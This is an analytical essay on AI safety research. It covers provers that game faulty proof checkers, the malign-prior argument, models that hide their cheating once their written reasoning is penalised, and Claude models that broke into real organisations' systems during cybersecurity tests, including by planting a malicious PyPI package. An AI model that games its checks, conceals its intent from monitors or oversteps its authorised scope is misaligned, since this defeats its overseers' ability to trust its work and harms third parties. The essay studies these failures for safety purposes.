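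This is a serious problem for guaranteed safe AI, because a world model and a safety specification are much of what Soares says is missing. Soares's argument seems right for a system that can do almost anything, but it is less convincing for narrow systems, since engineers can specify how a robot should brake without specifying everything that people value. Many narrow proofs, such as proofs that important software lacks certain security flaws, could reduce the danger from AI even if none of them makes the world safe.

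Bugs can also remain in code that a narrow proof doesn't cover. *Who watches the watchers* describes automated testing of a file-compression program that had a Lean proof of correctness. The testing found one bug in Lean's own supporting code and another in the part of the program that reads archives, neither of which the proof covered.

### A predictor with no stake in outcomes

LawZero, a nonprofit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded, wants to separate inference from aims in a different way. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a system that estimates what is true without trying to bring anything about. Its design has three stages:

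1. Software prepares the training data so that claims are separate from facts. If an article says that a drug works, the data records that the article made this claim. Only things like direct measurements, program runs and proofs go in as facts.
2. A *predictor* learns to estimate the probability of any statement. Its target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that follows from the starting assumptions and the data. A second component can suggest intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof sketch, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is.
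3. Ordinary code decides what to do with the predictions. It includes a *guardrail*, which asks the predictor how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

The predictor is meant to be disinterested because training never rewards it for the effects of its predictions. Suppose that forecasting a 90% chance of a bank failing would cause a panic that made the forecast accurate, while forecasting a 5% chance would cause no panic and also be accurate. If developers rewarded the predictor for accuracy after release, it could learn to prefer forecasts that make the world easier to predict. In LawZero's design, each training run uses a fixed set of data, so what happens after release cannot affect that run. When several forecasts would each be accurate if issued, the ordinary code chooses between them by explicit rules,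 such as picking the one with the lowest risk.

### What LawZero's theorem establishes

Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of the specified harm above a set limit. They group all possible predictors by loss, a measure of how far each one is from the target. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. They prove that, at every step of training,

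probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. This is because the dangerous share within each group is at most C × R, so the average across the groups is also at most C × R.

The hard part is to show that C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users before serious harm occurred. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this number only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

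But the bound depends heavily on independence. Suppose one predictor in 1,000 has a blind spot for gradual manipulation. That predictor might make all 10,000 errors together, so R would be about one in 1,000. If C were still 1,000, the bound would be 1, which rules out nothing.

The argument for a small C is that training gives no direct signal towards harm, so it could favour dangerous predictors only through an accidental correlation. This is plausible, but nobody can calculate C or R in practice. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar loss. Such a search could refute the claim that R is small by finding many of them, but it could not prove the claim.

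The safety case also needs the target itself to be safe. The data has to contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards, and small risks must not add up to a large one. If the guardrail allows 1,000 answers that each raise the odds of harm by 1%, together they could multiply the odds by about 21,000. People also have to specify the harm. Bengio and colleagues accept that a specification able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve alignment by itself, which is close to Soares's objection. They reply that theirs can be imperfect because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis. That is reasonable for a system that answers questions, but it would be much less reassuring if a planner searched for actions that passed the guardrail. The theorem does not cover agents built on top of the predictor.

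The proposal includes neither a finished algorithm for preparing the data nor an experiment with a working system. It also does little to support the claim that deduction is safe whoever does it. Most of the predictor's answers have no equivalent of Lean to check them, so people would have to trust the way it learned. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor might hold beliefs it cannot express in words. A further question is whether a predictor could contain malign hypotheses, which predict well in order to gain influence.

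### Misstated theorems

Even with a perfect checker, someone has to write the theorem in formal language, and it is easy to get this wrong. For example, Lean's natural numbers do not include negatives, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. The statement that (a − b) + b = a for all natural numbers is therefore false in Lean, because a = 2 and b = 3 give 3 instead of 2. Other mistakes produce a theorem that is true but much easier to prove than the intended one.

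Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited 13 versions of five collections of Lean problems, about 10,000 problems in all, including many repeats. Their automated checks raised 4,833 warnings and certified 398 defects. Half of the certified defects involved statements that Lean accepted without proof, which a prover might cite. The researchers also corrected 20 statements that were unprovable as written. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two, so such mistakes can make a prover look worse than it is. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found 16 unprovable problems in one of the same collections.

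Some mistakes in formal statements are noticed only when an AI system exploits them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount that Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, solved Erdős's problem 124 because the formal version was weaker than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed this until Aristotle found a trivial proof. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of research problems in Lean, periodically runs AI provers on its statements to find and revise incorrect ones.

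This does not catch everything. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reports further defects in that collection, including a version of a famous conjecture about four-dimensional shapes that lacked a necessary condition. It also warns against letting a prover change the definitions that a theorem uses. If a prover could redefine "prime" to mean any whole number, it could prove that every whole number is prime.

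### False proofs that passed

AI provers have also exploited faults in the checking itself. The clearest case is LongCat-Flash-Prover, a model from the Chinese company Meituan that trained by writing Lean proofs. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports that the model's success rate jumped after about 80 steps of reinforcement learning. The developers found that their checks covered Lean's rules and the wording of the theorem but let the model edit the surrounding material, and that it had learned to cheat by doing so. They wrote a stricter check, retrained the model from step 80, and compared the two versions on 1,024 training problems.

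| | Trained with the faulty check | Trained with the stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs that passed the original checks | 999 | 702 |
| Proofs that also passed the stricter check | 286 | 499 |

The stricter check therefore rejected about 71% of the first version's proofs that had passed the original checks. The second version still produced some bad proofs, but also many more good ones.

The other AI prover with documented cases is DeepSeek-Prover-V2. A bug in older versions of Lean could make an unfinished proof look complete, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three of the model's proofs that relied on it. The bug let these proofs avoid the normal check by Lean's *kernel*, the small core program that verifies each step. DeepSeek's researchers reported the problem in 2025, according to *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026).

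In July 2026 people found two bugs in the kernel itself. According to the release notes of Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, but it did not affect the method that Lean recommends for checking untrusted proofs. The other bug did affect that method, and Ramana Kumar, a researcher who works on verified proof checkers, used AI to produce a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and keep halving even numbers, and tripling odd numbers and adding one, you always reach 1.

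According to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the false disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker. The proof exploited unrelated bugs in Lean and nanoda. Up-to-date versions of nanoda rejected it, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the report. Independent checkers are still useful, but a hostile prover can look for a proof that several of them will wrongly accept.

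In September the security company Trail of Bits published a short, bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). Its researchers had found the fault that made the proof possible while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The fault was outside Lean's kernel, and anyone who looked at the list of assumptions behind the proof could see that it relied on more than Lean's usual axioms.

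These cases do not show how often AI provers cheat. Rute (2025), in a discussion among Lean users, called such exploits rare so far but thought they could become more common. Kumar and Trail of Bits were demonstrating bugs, whereas the LongCat and DeepSeek models exploited faults while proving theorems. That difference matters for the claim that a prover's motives are irrelevant, because an honest prover will hardly ever run into an obscure bug, but one rewarded whenever the checker accepts its proof has a reason to find it. Similarly, a planner that searches millions of plans will find the few with mistakenly high scores.

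*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a $256 bet on whether an AI-generated proof will fool experienced Lean users. Max, who has a background in formal methods and security, expects that within a year one will pass Lean's recommended check and mislead them for at least 48 hours. Thomas, who writes tools for Lean, expects AI systems to cheat but thinks people will catch them sooner, because Lean has many ways to inspect a suspicious proof. Max does not think Kumar's proof settles the bet, since anyone who reviewed it could see the trick. Both worry that training models against Lean and human or AI monitors could teach the models to deceive people more generally. That misalignment would come from learning to satisfy a faulty check, and a method for aligning learning would have to prevent it.

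## Whether inference can produce goals of its own

A prover that learns to exploit a faulty checker does so through training. More strangely, a process meant only to draw correct conclusions could come to contain something with goals of its own. Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that this would happen to Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction. This is called the malign-prior argument, after the *prior*, the probability that the method assigns to each hypothesis before it has any data.

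### How accurate prediction could favour agents

Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence of bits, such as a camera's readings, and its hypotheses are programs that output such sequences. It gives simpler programs more weight and then updates the weights on the data, as *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* explains. In the simplest version, a program L bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴸ and drops out as soon as it outputs a wrong bit. Suppose only two programs have correctly output 0101 so far. One is 20 bits long and outputs 0 next, and the other is 25 bits long and outputs 1 next. The first has 2⁵ = 32 times the weight of the second, so the method gives 0 a probability of 32/33, or about 97%.

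The method itself has no aims. But its hypotheses include every program, and some of the most successful ones might contain agents:

1. Some very short programs simulate whole worlds, because simple laws can have complicated results.
2. In some of these worlds, intelligent agents evolve and gain control of their surroundings.
3. The agents discover that their laws are simple, and realise that a program simulating their world would carry weight in someone else's Solomonoff induction.
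4. They work out which parts of their world such a program might read as its output. They use those parts to send accurate predictions of what that person will observe, so their program keeps its weight.
5. When the person faces an important decision, they send whatever prediction leads to the choice they want.

Mark Xu, in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), gives an example with humans as the agents. A program might simulate our universe and, from the year 2100, output 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 otherwise. People could make this program output any sequence they liked by moving iron. The program is too long to have much weight in the prior, so real agents would look for simpler outputs to control.

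The shortest way to predict what one person types could be to simulate another universe. Xu compares this to a programming language in which people must write every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. A program of 500 letters would take 5,000. If the language has a command that runs quoted text as an ordinary program, the same program takes only about 545 characters. Nearly all the work then happens in the ordinary language, without any safeguards the first language might have had. Solomonoff induction also ignores running time, so simulating a universe from its beginning carries no penalty.

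### What an agent costs in bits

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a predictor much like LawZero's, objects that a program which predicts well and then misbehaves must be longer than one which only predicts well. Ten extra bits of instructions for an agent would cut a hypothesis's prior by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and would probably also make its predictions worse.

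Xu answers that the program can contain only the laws of a world. The agents evolve and work out their strategy when the program runs, so the bad behaviour does not have to be written into it. This is a good answer for programs in general, but it is less convincing for the predictor in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, whose hypotheses are causal variables with a few direct links between them. An evolving world would probably be hard to describe briefly in that form.

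The agents still need a world, and describing it takes up space. Xu uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off depending on their neighbours. Xu estimates 4 bytes for the rules, 8 for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for a way of reading the output, then rounds the total to 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The 8 bytes are a guess, because nobody knows how large a pattern intelligent life would need.

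The agents can make up some of this disadvantage because they only need to predict well where it matters to them. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use the right version of the method, and that one decision in 1,000 is important. By ignoring everything else, the agents can put 10⁹ to 10¹² times as much weight on the cases they care about, an advantage of 30 to 40 bits. Researchers call this the *anthropic update*.

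But saving 30 to 40 bits would not offset the length of a 128-bit world, so the argument needs a further saving. An honest program uses bits to pick out one observer from a whole universe, and the agents might need fewer. Solomonoff induction does not rule out that its data come from inside a star, whereas the agents would consider only places where somebody makes decisions. Cole Wyeth, in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), thinks the argument depends mainly on whether this saving exceeds the length of the agents' physical laws. Wyeth once rejected the argument and now sees no obvious logical flaw in it, but doubts that the agents could win by much. Their program also loses weight whenever it predicts an intervention that does not happen. Wyeth guesses that the prior is not malign in practice.

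Michael Cohen objects in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* that the agents cannot know which part of their world produces the output. They might know nearly everything about the machine running them and still face 80 output instructions, each of which could write 0, write 1 or do nothing. That leaves 3⁸⁰ possibilities, or about 10³⁸, and no amount of intelligence would help the agents choose among them. Christiano replied that they do not have to choose, because they can ignore outputs that nobody could control and send their message through many of the others at once. An honest program also needs a complicated rule to read the bits from one particular camera. Christiano is right that only the comparison between the agents and the honest program matters, but his confidence that the agents would win by a huge margin rests on intuition, not calculation.

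### Limits on computation

No scientist or AI system could use the Solomonoff prior itself, because no program can compute it, as Sven Neth notes in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022). The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist builds an objection on this in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024). The agents could influence the exact prior, but they live inside a program, so they cannot simulate anyone who uses it. At best they can simulate people who use a practical substitute. The agents could not influence that substitute, because it would favour fast programs and theirs is extremely slow, since it has to simulate whole galaxies before they can act.

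One commenter replied that people often influence a process without being able to simulate it. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how to win its trust without fully modelling the government and the other nine. nostalgebraist answered that small errors might grow in this case, because the agents' model of the method would have to contain a cruder model of the agents, and so on. Neither had a formal model that could settle the matter.

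The *speed prior* penalises slow programs directly. Each doubling of a program's running time counts as one extra bit of length, so a program that simulates a universe for 10⁶⁰ steps loses a factor of 10⁶⁰ in weight. Taylor doubts in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* that this penalty is enough, because a program could reason abstractly about what agents in such a universe would do without simulating it. Abram Demski adds in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) that a human brain does roughly the same amount of computation for each thing it says or does. A penalty mild enough to allow long series of predictions would therefore also allow humanlike reasoning.

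These answers make the objection about extra length somewhat stronger again, because a program that does not simulate evolution cannot get its agents from a few simple laws and has to describe a reasoner instead. Demski replies that when the data involves people, any good predictor already has to describe how agents think, so a malign one may need very few additional bits.

### Whether the argument reaches trained networks

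Some critics accept that the Solomonoff prior may be malign but say this has little to do with machine learning. Training adjusts one network step by step and does not weigh every possible program, so they think deep learning does not meaningfully approximate Solomonoff induction.

Demski's version of the worry does not depend on that approximation. A rich enough set of candidates contains some malign ones, which pursue aims of their own. A powerful search keeps only candidates that score very well, and some of the malign ones will, so the search may select one. This argument shows that nobody has ruled the problem out, but it does not establish how likely the problem is.

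In a comment on Xu's post, Vanessa Kosoy names three conditions that make a system vulnerable:

- It prefers simple explanations.
- Its hypotheses are directly about its own observations, and not about a world that contains the system.
- It can reason well enough to work out what kinds of agents might be simulating it.

Kosoy thinks any powerful system needs to meet the first condition, and that it would be very dangerous to rely on a system not meeting the third, which leaves the second as the one to remove. Taylor reports a more specific suggestion from Christiano, that neural networks are probably benign if they never reuse their parameters. A convolutional network applies the same small set of parameters all over an image, so a large enough one could run the Game of Life. Without reuse, every step of a computation needs its own parameters, and simulating a world would take far too many.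 But the transformers behind language models reuse their parameters for every token, so Christiano's suggestion does not apply to them.

There is little evidence from real networks on whether inference can produce goals of its own. The Sokoban agent that learned to plan shows that training can produce search, but its plans were for solving the puzzle.

David Matolcsi makes the argument without Solomonoff induction in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024). In his example, people ask an honest oracle whether, in ten years, their president will be happier to have fought an alien civilization or to have given in to its demands. The oracle reasons that simulations of such moments probably far outnumber real ones. It expects the simulators to favour the aliens, and to show it an approving president only if it recommends giving in. So it predicts that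 the president will be happier to have given in. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) raises a similar possibility, that trained models might come to believe their data comes from simulated cameras.

This story comes closer than the original argument to showing that inference alone can go wrong, because nothing in it selects an agent. But the oracle never acquires a goal. Matolcsi attributes the error mainly to asking the oracle for a probability, which doesn't account for how much each case matters. Suppose there are a million simulated oracles for every real one, but the real decision affects a billion times as much as each simulated one. Weighing cases by importance would then give the real one 1,000 times as much weight as all the simulations together. Matolcsi also concedes that the problem is unlikely to have practical consequences soon.

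### From programs to traders

The argument carries over most directly to logical inductors, which use traders in place of programs. In *AI alignment topics*, Christiano asks for *benign induction*, a method that generalises reasonably quickly but avoids the "pathological" hypotheses that afflict both Solomonoff induction and logical induction. Failing that, he asks for a clear explanation of why those hypotheses won't be a problem.

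The list of traders includes every efficient one, including any that contain reasoning agents. Traders with good records gain influence over prices, so a malign trader could build up wealth through good trades and then spend it all to move one price that somebody relies on.

A simplified market shows what this would look like. Suppose the price of a sentence is the average of two traders' probabilities, weighted by their wealth. A malign trader with 90% of the wealth gives a false sentence 99%, and an honest one with the remaining 10% gives it 10%. The price is

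0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.10 ≈ 0.90.

When the deductive process shows that the sentence is false, the malign trader's share of the wealth falls from 90% to about 9%. It can't easily distort a price that much again, but by then someone may have acted on the 90% price. The theorems about logical inductors don't rule this out, because they concern the long run and allow any finite number of bad prices.

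Other steps in the argument are weaker in mathematics. Traders have limited running time, and simulating a universe would use some of it, though the limit is loose. A trader that may take n¹⁰ steps on day n could take 10³⁰ steps on day 1,000. The anthropic update also matters much less, because a theorem is true in every universe and an honest trader has no observer to locate. Nobody running a simulation can change the fact that 83 divides 8051. A trader that bets on a false sentence loses its money once the sentence is settled, though for a distant digit of pi that could take longer than anyone can wait.

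Demski asks whether some tasks share no information with agency, so that a hypothesis containing an agent would be penalized for the agent's full complexity. Much of pure mathematics seems to qualify. But Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory of logical uncertainty largely to predict what plans and software will do. A sentence about a program's output is mathematical even if the program is an AI system or a model of a city. A trader would need to know a lot about agents to trade well on such sentences, so the penalty gives the least protection in the uses that matter most for alignment.

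Demski also discusses a possible defence, which is to keep the 100 best hypotheses and predict only when they agree. If at least one of them is accurate and benign, a malign one can only agree with it or block the prediction. When they disagree, the system requests more feedback. In mathematics that feedback could be a proof, but people want probabilities mainly for sentences they can't yet prove. For those sentences, a single malign hypothesis could prevent the system from making a prediction.

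### What a plain proof search lacks

In a logical inductor, the theorems come from a deductive process that is separate from the competing traders. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this process to a theorem prover. The simplest prover writes out every string of symbols in order of length, runs a proof checker on each and stops at the first proof of the statement it was given. The statement and the rules alone determine which proof that is. The prover doesn't favor strings that resemble earlier proofs, and it never runs a string as a program, so even a string that described an agent could not act.

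Such a search is also far too slow to be practical. Three additions would make a prover more useful, and together they would make the malign-prior argument apply to it.

Three features could together allow an inference system to develop goals of its own. The first is learned guidance, in which a component that developers select for its results decides which inference steps to try. The second is selection for success across many tasks. A component that does well on a single theorem has no later influence to gain, but training that keeps whatever succeeds on a million problems would also keep a component that succeeded because success served its own goals. The third is a model of the world, because a component could wait for a chance to act on its goals only if it represented the people who use its results and when they would rely on it.

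| System | What gets selected | Across many tasks? | Model of the world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive proof search | Nothing | No | No |
| AlphaProof | The network that suggests tactics | Yes | Probably little |
| Logical inductor | Traders | Yes | In some traders |
| Language model that writes Lean proofs | The whole network | Yes | Yes |

The risk also depends on how people use the result. If they only want to know whether a theorem is true, a malign component could do little harm, because Lean checks the proof. But if they search for a program that provably meets a specification and then run it, the program could contain an agent that acts in ways the specification does not cover.

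In the malign-prior argument, the aims come from selection, which keeps any hypothesis that predicts well, whatever its reasons. An exhaustive proof search does not select anything for its track record, so the argument does not apply to it. To that extent, the hazard comes from learning. But it takes effect through deduction, because the simulated agents work out for themselves the plan to predict well and wait, which nobody writes into the program. A trained network could likewise have an aim that looks harmless in its weights and deduce only in use that it should behave well until people rely on it. A method for aligning learning would have to cover both a system's aims and what it can work out from them.

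## Whether good values survive long chains of reasoning

A system could start with aims that its overseers accept and still reason its way to a decision they would reject. In *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*, Dewey proposes training systems to reason as people do. This might make such decisions unlikely, because a very harmful one would have to come from steps that people endorse. The system also would not look for loopholes unless human reasoning endorses looking for them. A sensible person would not pick one bad plan out of ten million because of a mistaken score, as a planner might.

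Dewey did not expect the system to match human judgement exactly, and quoted Christiano's argument that it would not have to. Christiano argues that even a vague understanding of people is enough to know that they do not want to be killed. A system with a slightly wrong idea of what its user wants will still ask the user what to do and avoid manipulation, which lets people correct it. He compares this to a crater, where anything that lands inside ends up in the same place.

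The argument assumes that small errors stay small as the reasoning continues. But people can endorse every step and still dislike the result. Suppose an engineer asks a system to repair a server. The server depends on a database, so checking the database is part of the repair. The database needs a password, and there is one in a shared folder. The password also opens a supplier's records, which might explain the fault. A reviewer who sees one step at a time could approve each step, although the engineer never wanted anyone to read a supplier's records.

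### The arithmetic of a long chain

Even very reliable steps add up to an unreliable chain if nothing corrects the errors. If each step is sound with probability 0.999 and errors are independent, the chance that all of 1,000 steps are sound is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

| Steps | One error per 1,000 steps | One error per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | less than 0.01% | 37% |

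Checking changes these figures a great deal. If a system rereads its work and catches nine errors in ten, its success rate rises from the left column of percentages to the right one. Rereading again helps only if it catches errors the first reread missed. If one error in ten comes from a false belief that the system never drops, at most about 90% of its 1,000-step chains will be sound, however many times it rereads them.

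A proof checker removes the problem for formal proofs, because it rejects a bad step however long the proof is. Alpöge and Claude's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines. An unchecked argument of that length, with one error per million lines, would contain about 17 mistakes. Nobody has a similar checker for questions such as whether the engineer would mind.

Another remedy is to run the whole chain many times and take the most common answer. Out of 100 runs with the figures above, about 37 would be sound and agree with each other. The right answer would win easily if the other 63 went wrong in different ways, but it would lose by 63 to 37 if they all went wrong in the same way.

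Most errors of this kind are not misalignment. An assistant that books a train for the wrong day has failed its user unintentionally, and its next mistake will probably cause an unrelated problem. A misaligned aim would push many decisions towards the same result. A single error can still have a similar effect if it concerns what the system is allowed or supposed to do. For example, a system that wrongly concludes that its user has authorised something may then carry it out without making any further mistakes.

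### Erratic and systematic failures

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured whether models' failures become more erratic or more systematic as they reason for longer. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from run to run. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 3² = 9, all from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has a squared error of 9, but its average answer is 10, so all of its error comes from variance. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

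The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions that took more reasoning. This might only be because models are more erratic on hard questions, so they also compared runs of the same model on the same question. Runs with longer than usual reasoning were considerably more incoherent than shorter ones, but about equally accurate.

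This comparison holds the model and the question fixed, but it does not show that length causes the inconsistency, since a run may be long because it has already gone wrong. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because the models had more room to go back and correct themselves. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but did not change the bias. Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging is often impractical for an AI that acts in the world, since it usually cannot undo an action and try again.

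They also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that their ability to identify the right target improved faster than their ability to pursue it consistently.

Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results support this for tasks like the ones they used, with two reservations. First, incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when a model has not become more erratic. If bias² falls from 9 to 1 while variance stays at 1, incoherence goes from 10% to 50%. Second, they believe their tasks had no meaningful gap between what training rewarded and what people wanted. Where there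 is a gap, they worry that bias would come to dominate as models improve. Long reasoning therefore does not seem to create a consistent new aim by itself, but its effect could be different in a model that training has already tilted in some direction.

### More thinking and harmful requests

In 2024 OpenAI introduced *deliberative alignment*, which trains a model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. OpenAI later used it in o3 and o4-mini. The method relies on reasoning to protect good values. For example, a model that reasons before answering might notice that a user asking for a story about a chemist is really seeking instructions for making a dangerous chemical.

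But researchers soon found cases where reasoning made models less safe. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) reports that models became more responsive to malicious requests when prompted to reason step by step, and also after a small amount of extra training on school mathematics problems with worked solutions. Learning could explain the effect of the extra training, since it changes the model's weights, but a prompt leaves the weights unchanged. Whatever the model had learned about refusing was still there, and reasoning made it less likely to refuse. This is fairly direct evidence that inference can weaken the results of alignment training, though giving in to a malicious user is different from acquiring an aim of one's own.

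*Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment* (2026) adds that models became more accurate on ordinary inputs as they reasoned more deeply, but that deeper reasoning made them lose their alignment more often on inputs altered to mislead them. The researchers saw this in Qwen3 models and extended the tests to Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-4.6. However, some of the tests used LogicAsker, a set of logic questions. A failure there seems to be a mistake in logic under misleading conditions, which is weak evidence about the models' values.

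These results are compatible with deliberative alignment. Thinking probably helps when training has given a model something relevant to think about, such as a policy, and hurts when the extra text mainly lets the model find a reason to comply.

A model may also reason its way to good behaviour on grounds that would not last. OpenAI found an increase in *metagaming*, its term for reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario in front of the model. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, quotes Google's model reasoning that it should not hijack a compiler because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI". Most people would endorse that decision, but this reason would not deter the model if it thought nobody was watching.

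### Penalties on written reasoning

Dewey's proposal depends on human approval of the way a system reasons. An obvious way to apply it to a language model is to read the reasoning it writes and penalise the bad steps. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that when models meant to cheat on a task, their reasoning often included plain statements such as "Let's hack", which another model could flag. Penalising these thoughts made the models hide their intent, and most of the cheating continued.

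Google later got a similar result by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also fell on the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to earn the reward without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures:

- Words and phrases about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
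- Features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run where the penalty did not take the model's thoughts into account, such mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them not mentioned in the reasoning, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them not mentioned. A person reading the reasoning would have seen mentioned shortcuts fall from 89 to 80 and taken this for an improvement.

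This is a serious problem for the endorsed-steps argument, because endorsing the written steps is useful only if those steps produced the decision. Dewey had in mind a system that learns to reason as people do, which takes more than avoiding certain words. But a similar pressure will arise whenever developers reward a model for its results and also grade its reasoning. If a step helps the model earn reward but writing it down draws a penalty, the model scores best by taking the step without writing it down.

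Developers can reduce the pressure. According to thezvi, Google avoids training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues first trained a model to admit when a hint had influenced it, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for following misleading hints. Afterwards, it cheated undetected in 6% of its responses, compared with 88% for a model without the preliminary training. The model still cheated, but it usually said so, and a reviewer could have refused to endorse the step.

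Hard problems may also give some protection. According to thezvi, Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but it then does worse on hard tasks. The longest chains of reasoning may therefore be the hardest for a model to disguise.

### Four break-ins

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to find a secret on a fictional target's machines. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and those Anthropic studied most closely had about 1,300 to 2,100 actions each, so they are good examples of long chains.

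Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in its first account, in July, and considered them closer to operational failures because the models regularly wrote that they were in a simulation. The September assessment is harsher and identifies two kinds of misalignment, biased reasoning (reading evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on) and recklessness (continuing a task even when this could do harm).

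In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 decided to plant a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed, and spent most of the run trying to register an account there. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database.

To test whether Mythos 5 could have told that the system was real, Anthropic showed each piece of output from the run to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the history. The fresh copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly judged the system to be real for about 1% of its actions.

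The 1,000-step calculation does not describe this failure, because the model's errors were not independent. Its earlier conclusion shaped how it read everything that came later. If each reading had been an independent judgement with a 79% chance of being right, the majority of 100 readings would almost certainly have been right, and a longer run would have made the model more certain that it was on the real internet. Nearly all of the errors also favoured carrying on, so they were not erratic in the way Hägele and colleagues describe.

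Two further experiments suggest that the length of the run mattered. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to the upload, it acknowledged this in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, the figure had fallen to nearly zero, and it rose to about 40% late in the run, after the software had replaced the earlier text with a summary for the second time.

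Anthropic also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next move, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between. The weights and the instruction were the same in both cases. This is probably the best evidence so far that good behaviour can weaken during a chain of reasoning and action, though these replays started from a history that already contained a lot of misbehaviour.

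The endorsed-steps argument also depends on the reviewer judging the steps well. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, caught such behaviour reliably.

### Aims or inference

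One way to tell whether a fault lies in a model's aims or its inference is to correct the false belief and see whether the behaviour changes. A well-meaning model that has made a mistake should stop once it knows better. Anthropic's replays come close to this test, and their results differ between models.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name was almost the same as its fictional target's. It knew the company was real but assumed that the organisers had arranged for it to be part of the exercise. In replays, it acted against the company about 69% of the time. A domain record showing that the business was years old made almost no difference. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was harmless reading of pages. A firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. The fault seems to have been mainly in inference, since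 correcting the model's false belief about permission was enough to stop it. But the model considered whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays, and a more careful agent would have asked about this before acting.

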